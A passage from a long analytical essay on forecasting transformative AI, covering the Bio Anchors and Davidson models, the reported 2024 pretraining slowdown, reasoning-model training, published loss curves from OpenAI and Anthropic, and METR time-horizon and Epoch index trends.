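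Alexander goes further and suggests that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought the forecast very close. But this would hardly have changed the medium-horizon anchor in Cotra's model, which limits algorithmic gains to a factor of a thousand. At threefold a year, algorithmic progress reaches that limit by 2026 instead of 2040. The remaining gains must then come from budgets and chips, so the anchor stays at about 2044. To get an earlier date, Cotra would have had to raise the limit as well.

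The twelve orders of magnitude are also less certain than the growth rate. The short- and long-horizon medians are five orders apart, a gap that takes nearly 13 years to cover at 2.5-fold annual growth and 5 years at 10.7-fold. Alexander argues that the choice of anchor hardly matters on this scale, because the high and low anchors cancel out and the most plausible one is near the middle. That may well keep the average stable, but it doesn't narrow the range. Because faster growth shortens the delay from a higher requirement, the dispute over anchors mattered more in 2020 than it seems to now.

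### What moved Davidson's model to 2030

Crox's update made two changes to the framework. One of them, raising growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The update is often cited as evidence that the framework gives about 2030 with the right growth rates, but the change in growth alone did not move the date that far.

The other change lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could already do 2.5 percent of the work in AI research, and used Davidson's curve to extrapolate to the compute needed for 100 percent. This change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model's date for full automation was late 2028. Crox's headline estimate is later, about 2030, because it allows for slower scenarios,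 one of which runs to 2035.

Crox conceded that the 2.5 percent figure is hard to support with evidence, and considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible. Basing the estimate on the performance of existing AI systems instead of the brain is an improvement, because researchers can correct it every year as measurements get better. But the new requirement still depends on a guess about how much more compute it would take to go from a system that does a little research to one that does all of it.

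### The case that the method failed

Some critics think Alexander was too kind. One reply to the retrospective compares Bio Anchors to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough numbers to guess an unknown quantity. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The method works for estimating the number of car dealerships because people have a reasonable idea of each input, but it fails if the estimator has no idea of one of them, and averaging several uninformed guesses does not help.

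The same critic argues that the evolution anchor casts doubt on the method's more plausible-looking estimates too. Most of the computation in the anchor comes from nematodes, whose neural activity has little bearing on how to train an AI system, yet the method gives the anchor a weight of 10 percent. Alexander replies that the extremes cancel out, but that reply would not reassure a government whose economist had averaged a sober growth forecast with two far-fetched scenarios.

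This is a good criticism of the requirement, but it proves less about the rest of the model. Cotra's view that progress would come from more compute, in amounts a forecaster could measure and project, was controversial in 2020 and has held up well. Alexander adds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. The critic thinks the models that arrived in 2024 and reason at length before answering are such a paradigm, while Alexander considers the change too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. They mostly disagree about how large a change must be to count as a new paradigm, and neither specified a threshold in advance.

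David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a second weak parameter. Cotra estimated how AI algorithms of 2020 compared with the brain by looking at how human inventions compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. This suggested that the algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

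That cannot be right if algorithms improve. Even at Cotra's rate of one doubling every two years, they become a thousand times as efficient over two decades, and at threefold a year they improve by more than nine orders of magnitude. The comparison with kidneys and leaves could have been correct in 2020 only by luck. The number it produced affects the starting point, not the growth rate, so measuring trends later would not reveal the mistake. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed it.

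### What the record can test so far

Anyone can now check Cotra's forecasts of prices, budgets and the size of the largest training run. Algorithmic progress is harder to check, but nearly every estimate of it for language models is well above 30 percent a year.

The compute requirement can be tested only by ruling out low values. If developers pass a given amount of effective compute without producing transformative AI, the requirement must be higher, at least for the methods they used. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, multiplied by five years of threefold annual algorithmic gains, comes to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. This is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, yet by 2025 the world had not changed on the scale of the industrial revolution. Someone who accepts the faster algorithmic rate must therefore also rule out some of the lowest requirements, which makes the forecast slightly later.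 At Cotra's original rate, Grok 4 would still be below the lifetime median.

Cotra's horizon is how long a model must work in training before it gets useful feedback. It doesn't directly measure the length of the tasks the model can do afterwards. Alexander confuses the two in thinking that the record has ruled out the short-horizon anchor as well, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. Language models get feedback on every token in pretraining, yet they can do hours of work. This is evidence that training on short tasks can teach models to do much longer ones, which favours the short-horizon anchor.

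The short-horizon median of 10³² FLOP is about three orders of magnitude above Grok 4's effective compute. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, developers will reach that median in 2028 and the medium-horizon median in 2030. At Cotra's growth rate for the years after 2025, they would reach the two medians in about 2033 and 2039, even from the same starting point.

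## 2023 to 2026: the apparent stall in pretraining and the faster gains that followed

All of these projections assume that models keep improving as effective compute grows. Early evidence supported this assumption. In March 2023, OpenAI described how it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that improvement was slowing. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and that some employees did not find it reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant. Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator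 of AlexNet who had left OpenAI that year to found a rival company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but the supply of data from the internet does not.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to reports of a stall in pretraining that "there is no wall". Outsiders had little evidence to judge by, because most of the reports relied on unnamed employees who compared test results with what they had hoped for, and no company published the loss of its new models.

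OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, said each step of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. He found GPT-4.5 a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. It solved 37 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general model. But o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length, solved 87 percent. Developers paid 30 times as much per token of input for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July.

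The team behind GPT-4.5 had paid more attention to loss than to public benchmarks. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, the team thought these benchmarks had become unreliable because the same questions, or close variants, appear in models' training text. The team preferred to measure loss on OpenAI's internal code, which it kept out of the training data.

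### Three claims about a slowdown

People who said scaling had "hit a wall" could have meant at least three things. One was that the scaling law had failed, meaning that a larger run lowered the loss by less than the fitted curve predicted. Only someone who knew the run's loss and compute could check this.

The apparent stall could also mean that compute had stopped growing. Industry-wide, compute was still growing. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 25 times as much training compute as Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4, although much of it went into reinforcement learning. The explanation fits OpenAI better, because Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If a developer stops making its pretraining runs larger, its loss can level off even though the scaling law still holds.

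Or they could mean that each tenfold increase in compute had become less useful. Kaplan's scaling law predicts something like this. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same 11 percent, so the absolute reduction shrinks a little each time while the cost rises tenfold, and at some point a developer will gain more by spending the money on something else.

### How reasoning models improved

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning but kept the details secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025.

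The developer starts with a pretrained model and a problem whose answer a program can check. The model makes a group of attempts. Each attempt *i* earns a reward *r_i*, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the developer compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if *A_i* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, *A_i* is about +1.7 for each right attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds.

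DeepSeek used this method to raise a pretrained model's score on the same 2024 contest from 15.6 percent to 71 percent. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had given it examples of long reasoning.

A developer can also improve results by using more computation on each question. OpenAI's o1 solved 74 percent of the contest problems with one attempt at each, and 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Its successor, o3, scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation.

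AI capabilities improved faster in the period when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models may not explain the whole change, because April 2024 is five months before the o1 preview, but the date of a trend break in such noisy data is uncertain.

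Epoch AI also checked four measures of ability separately, and progress on three of them sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at those conditions. If so, an index built from popular benchmarks could overstate how broadly ability has improved.

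### Ord's argument about cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a series of 2025 essays that developers could not keep up these gains for long. Pretraining corrects a model at every token, but a reinforcement learning attempt of 10,000 tokens may reveal only whether the final answer was right. From OpenAI's graphs for o1, Ord estimated that raising its contest score from about 20 to 80 percent took 100 times as much thinking, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

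A developer can afford to multiply reinforcement learning compute by 10,000 if it starts as a tiny fraction of the training budget, but only once. By July 2025, according to xAI, Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining. Another tenfold increase would multiply the cost of the whole training run by more than five. Ord also argued that much of the benefit came from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost every time the model runs. He later argued that the hourly cost of some models was approaching the cost of hiring a person.

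Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. One of its readers proposed comparing how fast the cost of running AI systems doubles with how fast the length of the tasks they can complete doubles. A person also costs more to employ on a longer task, so if AI's cost per task doubles each time task length doubles, AI remains as cheap relative to a person as before. Ord's concern becomes serious if the cost grows faster than that. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score also falls quickly, so an ability that is too expensive at first may later become affordable.

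Open-weight models give some evidence of how much developers can improve models without better pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models to their release dates and the loss of their pretrained bases. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two move together.) At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace did not depend on lower loss.

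The models date from January 2025 to July 2026, and gains outside pretraining evidently continued through that period. But Ivanov's fit does not separate better training from longer and more expensive reasoning. Ord was right that the cheapest phase of reinforcement learning could happen only once, but his argument does not date the slowdown or rule out new gains in pretraining.

### OpenAI's loss data

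Two years after the reports of a stall, OpenAI released the loss figures that outsiders had lacked. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use loss to set shared limits on development. To support the proposal, he published the losses of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that was not in their training data. The table gives some of these figures. The GPT-3.5 figure comes from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token.

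| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The large improvement began with GPT-5.3.

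Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, was by 2026 at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to 13 models' results, leaving out an unreleased model. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

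Standard scaling laws would lead a forecaster to expect the opposite. Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and that the part of the loss above an irreducible level *E* falls as a power *b* of effective compute. The loss *L* then falls at the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = b \, \ln g \, (L - E)$$

As *L* approaches *E*, the right side shrinks. Steady growth in effective compute therefore produces a flattening curve, but OpenAI's curve got steeper.

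The formula can also be rearranged to estimate *g*. Nobody outside OpenAI knows *E* for its code, so the next table gives estimates for three possible values. They use a *b* of 0.178, which follows from the corrected Chinchilla constants, and typical losses of 0.90 before the break and 0.82 after it.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Implied growth in effective compute before February 2026 | After February 2026 |
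|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 15-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.9-fold | About 1,500-fold |

These figures are rough, because the Chinchilla constants describe ordinary text, and code may behave differently. But growth before the break is very low whichever value of *E* is right. Across the industry, training compute was growing about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency perhaps threefold, or about 15-fold combined. OpenAI's pretrained models gained far less than that before the break. If *E* is about 0.5, the steep part of the curve is roughly the normal rate, and the flat part is unusually slow.

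Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as evidence against a plateau but wanted to see loss plotted against training compute instead of dates. That graph would be much more informative because a scaling law predicts loss from compute. A flat line over time could mean either that the law had failed or that OpenAI had stopped making its pretraining runs larger.

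### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw offers a simple explanation for both the stall and the faster gains. gw notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, and gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. In gw's account, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could combine two years of ordinary improvements and use the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for another large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months.

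gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it. It fits the low growth before 2026 in the table above. It also means that much of the steep fall was catching up, so a forecaster who extended the steep line for several years would probably be disappointed.

Resumed growth in compute probably contributed to the faster gains, but OpenAI's experience suggests that it was not enough to explain them. GPT-4.5 reportedly had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, yet its loss was only 0.028 below GPT-4o's. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by only that much, one year of progress at the new pace would require more than five such increases. OpenAI's methods must also have improved, unless something had gone wrong with GPT-4.5. Both Kaplan's and Chinchilla's formulas would have predicted a larger fall from ten times the compute, although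 neither describes OpenAI's code, and GPT-4o already used some newer methods than GPT-4.

Statements from two Anthropic co-founders give more direct evidence that methods had improved. According to 机器之心, a Chinese AI news outlet, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, said that algorithmic progress had become so fast that a model's loss was now a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute.

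AI systems may have found some of these better methods. Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than better model design at small scale. They cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could have found many past improvements in training data through trial and error, by training models on different data and comparing them. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) describes METR's evaluation of Anthropic, in which the pace of progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. Staff informally reported that AI tools made researchers twelve times as productive. Progress would be expected to speed up less than productivity if experiments still had to wait for chips, which is O'Shei's main point. METR also noted that the public version of the evaluation left out most of the evidence it had found most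 informative.

AI assistance is a poor explanation for the break itself, given the timing. If OpenAI needed three or four months to train a model that appeared in March 2026, it had settled most of the design in 2025, when AI systems were much less useful to researchers. AI systems could have contributed more to the improvements later in 2026. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Pachocki's suggestion that AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

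nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, is also sceptical about AI-assisted research, at least as an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress on the ECI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for the earlier change, because they were not yet good enough. Perhaps both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later. This is a reasonable account of the ECI scores, but it cannot explain a fall in pretraining loss, which developers measure before that stage begins.

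The break could also come partly from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph does not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer, each would contain more to predict, so an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5 percent higher. That would make the flat part of the graph in 2024 look flatter than it was. It would not cause a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

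Ord raised the different objection that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. Ivanov measured open models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the relationship between loss and ability. However, OpenAI's training data could be more skewed towards code than theirs, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz nevertheless doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Models now solve open problems in mathematics, which makes it hard to believe that nothing real had changed.

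### Anthropic's curve

In December 2026 Anthropic published its own loss curve, starting with Claude 1, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve helps show whether the break was unique to OpenAI. Each company uses its own code, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
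| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The loss of released models fell by 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by roughly 0.025 a year from there to Fable 5.2, which is 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. That is a fairly modest change, though 机器之心 describes this curve as turning steeply downwards in 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models improved more quickly, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but three months is a short period for judging a trend.

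Anthropic therefore had nothing like a sevenfold acceleration over these years. This makes it more likely that most of the break had a cause specific to OpenAI, such as delayed work. A smaller acceleration across the industry is still possible. By the formula above, even a steady fall in loss requires effective compute to grow faster and faster as the loss approaches its irreducible level.

### Similar loss, different ability

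Kaplan published the figures partly to argue against using loss alone as a limit on AI development. His best evidence came from OpenAI's models, which Anthropic had scored on its internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their ECI scores are 22 points apart, which is more than a year of progress on the faster ECI trend. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. The scores of Anthropic's three Sonnet models similarly rose from 130 to 140.5 while their loss stayed at 0.279. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability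 but no upper bound.

The two measures also improved fastest at different times. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed, and another 27 in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.14. Their yearly gain was therefore higher before the loss began to fall quickly. METR estimated that the fall in loss accelerated 4- to 10-fold, allowing for uncertainty, but likewise found no comparable acceleration in the ECI.

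METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They present this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than METR's usual reports. Another possibility is that the gains from reinforcement learning had started to slow, as Ord expected, and better pretraining made up the difference. The index would then follow a straight line even though pretraining had replaced reinforcement learning as the larger cause of its growth.

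Loss may also become a less reliable measure of capability if governments or companies start to regulate it. Kaplan notes that a developer could raise a model's measured loss at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, because customers do not pay for low pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They also list Pachocki's own caveats, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go, which is also a problem for forecasters who extend the curve.

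### Which predictions of 2024 held up

Sutskever's remark about a plateau describes OpenAI's pretraining in 2024 and 2025 quite well. The employees who found Orion disappointing also seem to have been right, since ten times the compute had produced only a small fall in loss. But the plateau was temporary, though some had taken it to be permanent. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.144 between GPT-4.5 and the unreleased model of November 2026, somewhat more than the fall of about 0.114 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5.

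It is unclear whether the scaling law failed for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI has not published the loss it expected or the compute it used for each model. The data do show that a company can go nearly three years without much improvement in pretraining and then improve quickly, a pattern missing from the smooth curves in most forecasts. Sutskever's argument about the supply of text is also hard to test, because the companies do not say how much of their recent training data other models generated.

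The least accurate prediction has been that AI progress as a whole would slow. AI capabilities improved faster after 2024 than before, at first mostly without a drop in pretraining loss. People who expected reasoning models to take over from larger pretraining runs were right for about a year and a half, but then pretraining became important again.

OpenAI's next results should help show whether the faster gains are a brief catch-up or a lasting change. The Rupture Brief reports that Pachocki expects the next important set of abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach the low end of that range in about March 2027 at the new rate, or in early 2029 at the old one.

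## 2025 and 2026: extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can do

OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but was far more capable, so forecasters can't predict from loss alone when AI will be able to do a given kind of work. They can extrapolate test scores instead, but only until models answer nearly every question correctly, which usually happens long before they can do anything transformative.

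In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed a measure of AI ability with no maximum score, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasters quickly adopted it. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

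### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, or an estimate if METR has no reliable timings.

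The original set had 170 tasks, of which 66 were small jobs that programmers do all the time. Others were much longer, including open-ended problems in machine learning research that take an expert about eight hours. A program can check whether a model has succeeded.

METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people a time *t*, and the model's horizon is *h*, its chance of success is

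$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The constant *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at any other level of reliability, so a model with a 27-hour horizon would have the following horizons for two illustrative values of *β*:

| Required success rate | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
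| 80% | 6.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 46 seconds |

Critics often object to the 50 percent horizon because nobody would employ a person who fails half the time. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, but not 99 percent ones, because measuring those would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher reliability. If so, a stricter standard delays the forecast by a fixed period. A horizon ten times shorter is 3.3 doublings behind, which is a year if horizons double every 3.6 months and almost two years if they double every seven months.

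A model with a 50 percent success rate is more reliable at some tasks than at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the failure rate therefore depends on which tasks are in the set. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

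### From seven months to 3.6

METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fits a straight line. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR forecast that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

Growth then got faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January, METR (2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which left the long-run doubling time at 196 days. But *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that update, estimated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' compute.

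Growing tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the rate that METR reported ten months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the reported trend, but the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

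The table extrapolates from the 27-hour figure for November 2026 at both the new and old rates, assuming 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One work-year | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten work-years | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |

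The two growth rates give dates nine months apart for month-long tasks and almost three years apart for ten-year tasks. Even at the slower rate, AI would be able to do month-long tasks about two years before METR's original deadline, because horizons have grown so much since that forecast.

Individual measurements are much less certain than they look in this table. In January 2026 Cotra, who had joined METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. METR then estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative but warned that the 95 percent interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the original median, although METR measured it on different tasks.

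### The Epoch Capabilities Index and tests for acceleration

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, covers a wider range of abilities. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which a model's score on a test depends on the gap between capability and difficulty:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's capability, *b* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. If *a* is 0.1, those models should score 27 and 73 percent on a test of difficulty 140, and 2 and 12 percent on one of difficulty 170. An index built this way can keep rising after models have mastered the easy tests, as long as people keep writing harder ones.

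In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from a coding test called WeirdML. All except the WeirdML index had sped up. The researchers tried eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a definite date. They fitted every curve to the early data for each measure, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than choosing the curve that fits the existing data most closely, because a flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly.

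On every measure except WeirdML, the most accurate fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The WeirdML result is weak evidence of steady progress, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The other measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

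Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well. A straight line and a gentle curve give nearly the same forecast over six months but very different ones over five years. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to extend the line.

If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, at different times, a graph of the best model from any company could look like continuing acceleration. In that case, forecasters should extend the new, steeper line but not expect it to steepen again. Epoch AI's best fit, which has a single change of slope, is consistent with this, but equally consistent with a further acceleration that began too late for the test to detect.

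### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear definitions of success, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated goals and years of background knowledge. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and an employee who knows the project might be much quicker. AI systems did worse on METR's messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

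In its November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgement. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and they were improving on work that is harder to score. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff did not consider any of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

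OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI handles real work inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared these data with METR-style horizons at 80 percent success, which he estimated from models' ECI scores. For the leading models of September 2026, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one in Google's (about 9 minutes). When he used the same models for both horizons, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

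Part of this gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If a quarter of the requests inside a company are impossible as stated, no model can succeed at 80 percent of all requests, however short the tasks are. Naam discusses this objection. He also relied on estimated horizons, because METR had not measured all of these models.

If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 133, or about seven doublings, it would only postpone the dates by about two years at the current rate. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, but it is the right kind of evidence, because transformative AI depends on doing real work.

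### Whether an hour is a constant unit

A time horizon has a natural unit, which the ECI lacks. Whether going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150 depends on the conventions of the index. Even with hours, doubling the time horizon from one to two may not be as hard for an AI system as doubling it from ten to twenty.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian estimated the relationship between difficulty and human time from the data, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose close to linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

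A model series that improved steadily would cross the flat stretch quickly, and its time horizon would seem to grow faster. This could distort the early part of METR's trend, but it cannot easily explain the fast growth since March 2025, because the best models' horizons had already passed 30 minutes by then.

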